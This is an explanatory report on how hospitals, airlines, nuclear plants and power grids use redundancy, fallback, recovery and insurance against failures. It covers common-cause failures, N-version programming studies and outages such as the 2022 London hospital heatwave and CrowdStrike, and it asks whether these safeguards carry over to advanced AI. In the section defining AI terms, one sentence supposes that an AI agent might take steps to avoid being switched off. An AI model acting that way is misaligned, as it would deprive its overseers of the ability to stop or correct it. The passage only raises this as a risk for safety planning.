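# Institutional safeguards against routine system failures, and whether they can cover advanced AI

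## What are redundancy, fallback, recovery and insurance meant to do?

Hospitals, airlines, power grids, banks and computer services all depend on systems that sometimes fail, and they have developed common safeguards against the damage. Redundancy means having more than one component or system able to do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Fallback is a simpler or manual way of keeping a service going, usually at a lower level, while the main system is out. Recovery means restoring the failed system, its data and its normal service. Insurance is a contract in which another party agrees, for a premium, to pay for some of the loss. Institutions developed all four for machines, buildings and ordinary software. They are now giving work to AI systems, which also fail, and it is an open question how much of this protection carries over.

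### A hospital without its records

A server failure can take down a hospital's electronic patient records. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US government's office for health information technology, treats such an outage as inevitable for every hospital with electronic records and gives figures for what hospitals should have ready.

When a system fails, the first protection is a spare. ONC advises large hospitals to keep a second site more than 50 miles away that holds current patient data and can run the whole record system within eight hours. Ideally, managers should decide whether to switch to it within the first two hours of an outage. In a power cut, batteries or a flywheel should keep the computers running for at least ten minutes, after which a generator with two days of fuel on site should power essential functions.

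Until the second site is up, the wards work on paper. Each keeps enough forms for at least eight hours of orders, drug charts and test requests, which is about as long as the second site may need to start. A read-only copy of the records, ideally no more than an hour old, lets staff look up a patient's history. Technicians then restore lost data from a daily off-site backup, and staff enter the day's paper notes into the system once it is running again. Insurance that covers interruption may pay for overtime, outside technicians and lost income, perhaps months later, but it does not get patients their drugs any sooner.

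The intensive care unit of King's College Hospital in London lost its clinical records without warning for eight hours. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) report in *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* that staff switched to paper, kept the service going and restored the system in a controlled way.

Another London failure was much worse. On 19 July 2022, as the temperature in the city passed 40°C, the trust that runs Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals lost most of its clinical computing. It had two data centres, and the plan was that either could stand in for the other. According to the trust's review (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023), the air conditioning at the Guy's data centre cut out, the room went above 50°C, and staff prepared to move services to St Thomas'. But the storage at St Thomas' was failing that same afternoon, and at 17:45 the trust declared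 a "Paper Hospital".

The paper fallback worked fairly well. Over the next two weeks the trust received 64% of its usual July referrals and managed 84% of outpatient appointments, 71% of planned surgical admissions and 68% of diagnostic tests. The previous night's backup had also worked, so the trust risked losing at most a day's changes, on eleven storage components. But recovery took weeks, and important instructions for it were stored on one of the damaged servers. The trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology alone, the kind of expense people buy insurance to cover.

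### Preventing a failure and limiting its damage

The trust could have prevented this outage. An internal review of a £195,000 request to replace the air conditioning at Guy's was still under way when the heat arrived. New cooling units would have made the failure less likely, while a cupboard full of paper forms only reduces the harm once a failure happens.

Economists make the same distinction under different names. In *Prevention and Precaution* (2025), a survey of the economic literature, "self-protection" is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, and "self-insurance" is spending that lowers its severity. The term "self-insurance" is slightly misleading because it need not involve an insurer. The paper forms count as self-insurance.

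Both kinds of spending act on one quantity, the expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \text{failures per year} \times \text{average loss per failure}$$

The first factor is the frequency and the second the severity. For an outage, severity depends mostly on how long it lasts and how much harm each hour does, so it helps to split it:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \text{frequency} \times \text{hours per outage} \times \text{loss per hour}$$

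*Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites an investigation of a busy urban emergency department that lost access to its electronic records twelve times between May 2016 and December 2017, for 58 hours in all. That is about seven outages a year, averaging just under five hours each, or 35 hours a year.

A spare server that takes over successfully in half of those cases would halve the frequency of outages, and the department would lose about 17 hours a year. The spare doesn't make any server more reliable, and two servers break down about twice as often as one, but it prevents outages that the doctors would have seen. Redundancy is therefore damage limitation for the staff who maintain the servers and prevention for the doctors who use them.

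Faster recovery shortens each outage. If technicians can restore the records in half the time, the department again loses about 17 hours a year, though it still has seven outages. Fallback reduces the harm done in each hour of an outage, without changing the number or length of outages. The London activity figures give only a rough idea of the size of that reduction, because a count of appointments is a poor measure of how safe or thorough they were.

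Insurance changes none of the three factors directly. It moves some of the hospital's loss to the insurer without reducing the total. The total falls only if insurance changes what people do, for instance because an insurer refuses to cover a hospital that has never tested its backups. Insurance can also change behaviour for the worse. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting property. It cut its inspectors and pushed those who remained to sign up riskier buildings. Fires and explosions increased, the currency profits more than covered the claims, and the public bore the rest of the losses. Since this is one unnamed company, we can conclude that an insurer can lose interest in safety, but not how often that happens.

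An average also hides how long individual outages last. Ten outages of eight hours and one of eighty hours add up to the same total, but a ward with eight hours of paper forms can cope with each of the short outages and not with the long one. A similar problem arose at the Guy's and St Thomas' trust, which rated each risk out of five for both likelihood and consequence, then multiplied the two ratings. In 2018, after a cooling unit tripped in hot weather, the trust scored overheating at the St Thomas' data centre at 20 out of 25. Improvements to the airflow brought the score down to 10, and in January 2020 managers closed the entry and merged it with four others. A low likelihood rating can push even a catastrophe down the list, and likelihood is usually the less reliable of the two estimates.

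### Failures that come together and failures that spread

A routine failure is one that people expect to recur over a system's life, so they can prepare for it without knowing when it will happen. A hospital in Salt Lake City had a computer system that was up 99.85% of the time, which still leaves 13 hours of downtime a year. The heatwave is a harder case, because a failure can be foreseeable without anyone having treated it as routine. Forecasters gave several days' warning, yet when the London trust's auditors looked at the main risk registers of several other health service organisations, they found none that listed extreme heat or a loss of air conditioning as a risk.

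The trust's redundancy was defeated by a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, lists temperature, vibration, contaminants, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the usual causes, and warns that such failures can make a classical reliability model dangerously underestimate risk. Two machines that are each down one day in a hundred would both be down one day in ten thousand if they failed independently, but they will be down together more often if a hot day can stop both.

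Such failures have occurred in virtually all complex technologies that rely on redundancy, according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note from the nuclear industry. The note adds that people use the term "common-cause failure" in different ways. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses it broadly. Its first criterion covers both components that have failed and components with a defect that would have made them fail if they had been needed, so a spare that stopped working months ago can count even if nobody has tried to use it.

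The two London data centres were less than two miles apart, whereas ONC suggests 50 miles for large American hospitals. In the heat, the cooling failed at Guy's. At St Thomas', most of the cooling kept running and the room peaked at 36.2°C, below the equipment's limit of 40°C. The trust concluded that the failure there probably came from a combination of old storage, very dry air and warmth. Both sites had ageing equipment, partly because a new records system was due the following April and managers had been reluctant to invest in the old one. This looks like a second shared cause, which putting the buildings further apart would not have removed.

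Tight coupling is a different problem, in which one part's failure spreads to others before anyone can intervene. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US patient-safety agency's note on Perrow's best-known book, explains that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period. According to the note, hospitals are the only health care organisations that fit this description. Perrow contrasts a dam, where nobody can isolate the part that has given way, with a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher or put off a mistaken decision.

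Perrow's central claim is that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants, small failures will eventually interact in ways that no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and spread. He calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in such systems, however rare they are. Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations dispute this conclusion.

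A "normal" accident in this sense is almost the opposite of a routine failure. A hospital can plan for losing a server because it has seen servers fail before, while a normal accident comes from a combination of failures that nobody has seen. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) also reserves the term for cases in which everyone tried hard to be safe, so he excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. The London outage would not qualify either, since many of the faults behind it were known but unrepaired.

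### What the safeguards take for granted

All four safeguards rest on assumptions that nobody writes into the plan. Six of them matter most.

1. Backups fail separately. The two data centres did not.
2. Someone notices the failure. A blank screen is hard to miss, but its cause may not be obvious: at King's, as Lalmahomed and colleagues found, patchy network loss delayed staff in working out whether the network or the server was at fault. At St Thomas' the remote temperature monitoring ran on the same storage that was about to fail, and its connection dropped at 13:28, as the room was heating up.
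3. There is time to act. The first high-temperature alert at Guy's came at 11:29 and the air conditioning failed at 12:50. Staff had called an engineer at 11:54. He or she arrived at 13:55.
4. A substitute exists. Paper replaced the computers for most of the trust's work, but some services had to stop altogether. ONC also warns that many organisations are likely to have employees who do not know how to work from paper records.
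5. The loss can be repaired or paid for. Specialists can recover data from a damaged disk, and an insurer can make good a sum of money. During the outage one patient could not have a transplant when donor organs became available. Surgeons elsewhere used one of the organs for another patient, and the other went unused. The first patient later had a successful transplant, but no backup or payment could bring back the unused organ.
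6. The failing system does not work against the safeguard. Hot weather does not go looking for the spare. A criminal with ransomware may well do so, and ONC advises hospitals to keep their backup storage apart from normal file storage with such attacks in mind. Even there the opponent is a person who has broken into the system, and the records software has no part in the plan.

### The AI terms

A foundation model is a large AI model on which firms build many products and services. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, rather than only producing text for a person to read. For example, a program that books a patient's follow-up appointment and orders the drugs is an agent, but one that only drafts a discharge letter for a doctor to check is not.

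The provider supplies the AI model or system, and the deployer, here the hospital, uses it in a service. There may be more than one provider, because the firm that sells the letter-writing program may have built it on another company's foundation model. A hospital could buy a second program from a rival seller as a backup and find that both run on the same model. It would then be in roughly the same position as the London trust with its two data centres.

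Advanced AI here means the most capable foundation models, the agents that run on them, and the more capable systems that may follow. It excludes single-purpose software such as spam filters. Some of its failures look familiar, most obviously an outage at the provider. Others are unlike anything that happens when a server breaks. A model may keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, and an agent might take steps to avoid being switched off.

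## How much safety does a backup add?

The value of a backup depends on how often each unit fails and how often the units fail together. Engineers can usually measure the failure rate of one unit. Joint failures are much rarer, so there is less data on them, and designers have often just assumed that units fail independently. This assumption makes the arithmetic easy but usually overstates how much safety the backup adds.

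### Independent failures

Suppose a unit fails with probability $p$ each time somebody needs it. Two units fail independently if the failure of one is no evidence about the other, and in that case the probabilities multiply. If any one of $n$ units can do the whole job, the job fails only when all of them do:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, adding a third unit lowers the chance that every unit fails from one in ten thousand to one in a million. Each extra unit divides that chance by a hundred.

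This works when a failed unit simply stops, as a dead generator does. A unit that keeps running and gives wrong answers is harder to deal with, because when two units disagree nobody can tell which of them is right. The usual remedy is to run three and take the majority answer. Such a system fails if exactly two units fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$P(\text{majority fails}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

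For $p = 0.01$ this comes to 0.000298, which is about three times worse than a pair in which either unit will do, but over thirty times better than a single unit. If the units are wrong more than half the time, voting makes things worse, since the majority will usually be wrong. Both formulas assume that the switch or the voting device never fails, but it is an extra part that can fail too.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

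The simplest way to allow for common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers began to use in the 1970s. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each unit's failures comes from causes that hit all the units at once, and that the rest happen independently. Two units then fail together if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail on its own:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

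If $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, shared causes add 0.001 to the probability that both systems fail, and coincidences add only 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent.

| Arrangement | Failure probability if independent | Failure probability if $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two units, either is enough | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
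| Three units, any one is enough | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| Three units, majority vote | 0.000298 | 0.00124 |

The third unit adds almost nothing, because $\beta p$ stays the same however many units there are. Duplication can make the system at most $1/\beta$ times as reliable as a single unit, or ten times here, and two units already make it more than nine times as reliable. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would cut the pair's failure probability to about 0.0006, lower than any number of units could reach at the old value. Money for a third machine may therefore be better spent on moving the second one to another building.

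Nuclear engineers have long used 0.1 as a rough default for $\beta$. Estimates from plant records for equipment such as pumps, valves and diesel generators mostly range from a few per cent to about 10 per cent. They depend partly on what the analyst counts. The NRC's broad definition includes hidden defects, so it gives a larger share than counting only units that actually stopped together. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. Some real causes disable only two out of three, so the model can slightly overstate the chance that the third unit fails too.

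### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Spare hardware protects against parts that wear out. It does much less against a mistake in the design, because every copy contains the same mistake. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that identical programs given identical inputs will all fail together. Running the copies slightly out of step can help, since many bugs appear only when the machine is in a particular state. In one set of records from Tandem computers, which worked this way, the system tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software. But a program with the wrong formula will still give the wrong answer on every machine.

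The more ambitious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the computer takes the majority answer. Some advocates hoped that the individual programs would then need less testing. By the 1980s engineers were using a two-program version. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs gave different outputs.

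Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check them against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any textbook but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

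Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same million random cases, which they estimated were equivalent to about twenty years of use. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. Even so, two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

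If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, they would have failed together by chance on about 126 cases, a tenth of the actual number. The test statistic for the difference was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but sometimes fails on a computer that rounds its numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, even though they were 3,000 miles apart.

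### The critics and the reply

Advocates of N-version programming objected to the result, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Most of the objections were about method. Critics called the experiment a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, on a problem too small to leave room for diversity. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average only seven times in ten thousand, far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The 200 cases were an entry check, run after the students' own testing. The UCLA specification was longer because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which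 left them less room to differ.

The critics also claimed that their own studies had reached different results. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested whether programs failed independently. That study had counted identical faults in the code. But different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and the outcome of a vote among the programs depends on their failures. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had collected the same kind of data from 20 programs and also rejected independence.

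Mark Joseph, another former student of Avizienis, argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if most of its programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong in any way. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of a program that has to keep an aircraft flying, but for the Gothenburg signals, a disagreement means a red light and a late train, which is much better than a collision. Programs that often fail together may still be useful where it is safe to stop, provided they fail in different ways. The distinction between similar and different errors made little difference in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because every output was a yes-or-no value, and two programs that get the same value wrong must agree.

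Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the main issue, partly because they claimed so little. They said that their programs did not fail independently and that this result might not extend to other programs. The critics were right that small programs written by students cannot show how large the effect would be in industry, but neither can the university experiments the critics preferred.

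### How much the extra programs helped

The extra programs still helped considerably. Using the same data, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that the average program failed on 0.0698% of cases and the average group of three, with majority voting, on 0.0037%, a 19-fold improvement. Putting the average program's failure rate into $3p^2 - 2p^3$ gives a predicted improvement of nearly 480-fold, about 25 times the actual one.

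In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from about twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the researchers had simulated. These are averages over all possible groups of three, but a buyer gets only one group. In Knight and Leveson's data, some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

It is hard to decide whether three ordinary programs are a better purchase than one excellent program. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that they are, and that their advantage grows as the programs improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set, the benefit of voting fell at first and then tended to rise. In the NASA data, however, the benefit tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can assume in advance which way the trend will go.

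### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. In actual use the inputs vary, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of $\theta^2$ over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

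$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Inputs to a real problem are almost never equally hard, so separately written programs are likely to fail together more often than the simple formula predicts.

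Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another, and the two sets are equally likely. Over many tosses, each coin shows tails half the time. But both show tails with probability $0.5(0.4^2) + 0.5(0.6^2) = 0.26$, slightly above the 0.25 expected of independent coins. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first is evidence that conditions favour tails, just as one program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult.

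The effect is much larger when the difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and the other 1% are hard to varying degrees. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two separately written programs fail together 0.37% of the time, so adding the second prevents little more than a third of the failures. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only 0.003% of the time.

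Eckhardt and Lee asked how many programs a designer would need to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, starting with programs that each fail in two cases out of ten thousand. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. When some inputs were harder than others, in a pattern they thought reasonable, the number rose to seventeen. They had to guess at the pattern because nobody had the data, but they assumed that no more than a tenth of programmers would get any given input wrong.

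Adding programs can even make a system worse. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single program has a 40% chance of handling it correctly, but a majority vote among many programs will almost certainly get it wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability is lowest with seven programs and rises with more.

The same reasoning applies to machines. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes a model in which a component's chance of failing varies with its operating conditions. Whenever that chance varies, a group of similar components is less reliable than it would be if they failed independently. For the two London data centres in July 2022, the condition that made failure more likely was a day above 40°C.

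### Making the backups different

If the trouble is that everyone finds the same things hard, one solution is to choose teams or methods that find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. Suppose one program comes from method A and the other from method B, with difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Then:

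$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The variance is now a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the pair fails less often than two independent programs would. In the coin example, if one coin has a 0.4 chance of tails when the other has 0.6, and these chances swap under the other conditions, both come up tails with probability 0.24.

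It is less clear how useful this is in practice. Littlewood and colleagues say there is currently no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. The more modest conclusion is that using two different methods of equal quality is better than using the same one twice, at least when a single working unit is enough. This doesn't always hold with majority voting, where three different methods can, in some constructed cases, do worse than one method used three times.

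The case for mixing methods also assumes that both produce equally good programs, which may well be false. If method B's programs are much worse than method A's, two A programs may be safer than one of each. To choose, a manager would need to know how often each method's mistakes cause failures in use, and hardly anybody has those figures.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to develop separate versions of flight control software. Airbus deliberately used different methods for the A320's software. Boeing decided against separate versions for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. A mistake in the requirements goes into every version, however different the programmers are. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

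### What testing can establish

When the reliability target is modest, engineers can do without this theory by testing the whole system, backups included, and counting how often it fails. A system that fails with probability $p$ per demand will survive $N$ demands with probability $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 1% when $N$ is about $4.6/p$. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, testers need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For once in ten thousand, they need about 46,000. The builders of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the reactor.

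Civil aviation regulators require far more. They want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the lifetime of a whole fleet, which engineers usually take to mean one in a billion per flight hour. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated what it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for a single failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Even then, a single failure would be very weak evidence about the rate.

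Testing the parts of a system and multiplying their failure probabilities gives a reliable answer only if the parts fail independently. Suppose three programs run once a second and vote on the output, and tests show that each fails about once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the voting formula gives a system failure probability of roughly one in a hundred million per hour, which is too low to measure directly. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate, the true figure could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

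A long test cannot establish that the programs fail independently either. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Tests can reveal dependence when joint failures are common, but they cannot rule it out at the low failure rates that matter here.

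Butler and Finelli's argument is about what engineers can know in advance, and a system may be extremely reliable even if nobody can prove it. When Littlewood and colleagues wrote their review in 2001, no one had reported a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs. That record is encouraging, but it does not show how much the second program contributed to it.

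### Two engines over an ocean

Jet engines are easier to assess than software, because airlines fly enough hours to measure how often an engine stops. From the 1950s, US rules generally kept two-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began to approve routes up to two hours from an airport, and in 1988 up to three, for aircraft and airlines with good enough records. The target for three-hour routes was about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours.

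At that rate, the chance that one of the two engines stops on an eight-hour flight is about one in 3,100. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on roughly one flight in 50 million. But if 1% of shutdowns had a cause that stopped both engines, a double failure would occur about once in 600,000 flights. Nearly all the danger would come from shared causes, and a more reliable engine would not by itself change that proportion.

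Maintenance is an obvious shared cause of failure. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to Nassau. The crew shut down one engine as its oil ran out, and the other two then failed. The aircraft glided towards the sea until the crew restarted the first engine and returned to Miami. The third engine gave no protection because the same mistake had affected it. Rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft now restrict airlines from working on both engines during one maintenance visit, unless different people do the work or there are additional checks.

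Two-engined airliners now routinely cross the oceans, and there is no known case of one crashing on such a route because both engines failed independently. The second engine has worked as a backup because engines are very reliable, airlines keep measuring them, and the rules address causes that could stop both. A shared cause can still stop both engines, however. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus leaked fuel from one side over the Atlantic, and the crew, who had not recognised the leak, opened a valve that let fuel from the other side leak out too. Both engines stopped, but the aircraft glided to a landing in the Azores and no one died.

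### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had thirteen emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. One generator was out for maintenance, and the other twelve started. Less than an hour later a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences flooded the site. Eleven of the twelve generators stopped supplying power, and fuel melted in three reactors.

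The eleven generators failed together because a wave reached the equipment, so the relevant probability was that of a wave high enough to do so. It would have been about the same with twice as many generators in the same places. If each generator had instead failed independently one time in a hundred, the probability of all eleven failing together would have been $10^{-22}$.

The plant did have some diversity in its generators. Most needed seawater for cooling, but three used air and stood in other buildings. The flood did not disable any of these three, but two could not supply power because water had reached the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors. The third, at reactor 6, still had working connections and supplied enough power to keep reactors 5 and 6 from melting down.

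## How do services keep running during a failure and recover after it?

When all the backups fail, as nearly all the generators did at Fukushima, an institution has to manage without the system until somebody repairs it. Fallback and recovery depend on people much more than redundancy does. A second server can take over automatically, but a hospital ward that switches to paper needs nurses who can find the forms, fill them in and get them to the laboratory.

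### Wards without their records

A ward that has switched to paper has to send laboratory requests by hand and get results on paper or by telephone. Treatment continues, but without the software's checks, such as the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. According to *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of experts' views in western Austria, copying by hand makes mistakes more likely, and the missing checks make them harder to notice. Staff can also make mistakes when they type in the paper notes afterwards.

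*Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) searched 80,381 reports of patient safety incidents and found 76 that explicitly involved an outage. Laboratory orders and results accounted for 37 of them and medication for 11. In 35, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital did not have one. Staff had carried out the procedure successfully in only 21. We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers, because staff choose what to report and may report less when they are busy with an outage. But the numbers suggest that many hospitals had plans that staff mostly did not put into practice.

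A fallback that keeps the service going can still let errors through. After an unplanned outage in intensive care at King's College Hospital, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy (2019, abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*). Pharmacists had double-checked the charts, but not consistently, because of when the outage happened.

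In the longest of these outages, a large English teaching hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. For *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) spoke to 16 doctors, nurses, healthcare assistants and board members two to five months later. The hospital had recorded no harm to patients, but the staff disagreed strongly about whether a major incident could have happened. Although formal guidance existed, people mostly relied on workarounds they had devised themselves. These workarounds may have prevented harm, but unwritten ones are hard for the next shift to learn.

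Emergency departments had substantially more work during another major breakdown, while the effect on crowding varied, according to *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*. Two hospitals recorded their patients on paper and a third used a spreadsheet, so figures from before and during the breakdown are not fully comparable. Staff may have kept patients moving by working harder, which they can do for a shift or two but probably not for weeks. After a successful cyberattack, hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on downtime procedures and lose an average of $10 million, according to figures in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on health care and computer failures.

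Even with outages, electronic records may be missing less often than paper ones were. *No paper, but the same routines* (2008) studied two Norwegian hospitals that had given up paper records. One senior doctor guessed that 10 to 20% of patient information used to be missing at night, compared with one or two per cent under the electronic system, outages included. Doctors there had experienced only planned outages and short unplanned ones, and none reported any resulting problem for patients. But an outage makes every patient's records unavailable at once, whereas paper records went missing one patient at a time, so hospitals need a plan for outages even if the average patient is better off with electronic records.

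### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects business computers from attack. Millions of Windows machines received it at the same time, and those that installed it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers crashed whenever they started and could not easily download a repair, so technicians generally had to go to each one.

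The speed of recovery therefore depended on staffing. If a hospital has 5,000 affected computers and each takes 15 minutes to repair, the repairs take 1,250 hours of work. A team of 25 technicians would need 50 hours, working without breaks. Spare computers didn't help if they also ran Falcon.

A group at the University of California, San Diego, was already scanning hospital networks from the outside to detect ransomware attacks, so it could measure the outage as it happened. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) studied US hospitals that used records software from Epic, a large supplier. Every three hours, they counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses answered a signal. They recorded a disruption if the count differed from the hospital's average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations.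 About every two and a half hours, they also contacted the interfaces through which Epic systems share patient data.

The study detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Most of the disruptions it timed ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. Of the 1,098 services that went down, it classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half of the total, either had no bearing on care or could not be identified.

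Some hospitals would have departed from their averages on an ordinary day, so the 759 may include a few false alarms. But the Epic interfaces went down 128 times on 19 July, compared with about six times a day in the two weeks before and about ten times a day afterwards, so something very unusual clearly happened. CrowdStrike may not have caused every disruption, because the scans could not establish which networks ran Falcon, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service also had an outage that night. The scans could also have missed hospitals whose public servers kept running while the computers on the wards crashed. Because they measured services, they do not show how many patients were harmed.

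### How a power grid gets through a fault

A hospital can tolerate delays of minutes or hours, but electricity supply has to match demand almost continuously. If a power station stops, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). Grid operators therefore keep reserves, which are generators, batteries and large users that can change their output or consumption at short notice.

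Primary reserves respond automatically within seconds and stop the frequency from falling further. Secondary reserves take over during the next few minutes and bring it back to normal. Operators then call on tertiary reserves, which free the faster ones for the next fault. The countries of continental Europe share enough primary reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of two very large nuclear reactors.

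If the grid's frequency keeps falling, automatic devices cut off a few customers as a fallback so that most keep their power. This is known as load shedding. According to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, load shedding on the Iberian Peninsula starts with pumping stations, followed by industrial users who have agreed to interruptions and then some lower-priority local networks.

Operators also follow a rule called N-1, under which a grid with $N$ elements must be able to carry on within its safe limits after losing any one of them. An element may be a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical lines can each carry 1,000 MW and together supply a city that uses 1,200 MW. With both working, each carries 600 MW and nothing seems wrong. If one fails, the other has to carry 1,200 MW, overheats and disconnects too. The operator must therefore limit the flow to 1,000 MW,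 half of what the lines could carry. In general, for $n$ identical lines of capacity $C$:

$$\text{safe flow} = (n-1)\,C$$

With five lines, the operator can use 80% of the total capacity.

After any failure, the grid may not survive another, so operators have to rearrange it promptly. N-1 therefore depends on operators having time to do this before the next failure and knowing how the remaining equipment will behave, and neither condition held in Spain.

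### Ninety seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened an investigating panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by two people from countries the blackout had not affected. In its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel concluded that the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage, but it found no single cause.

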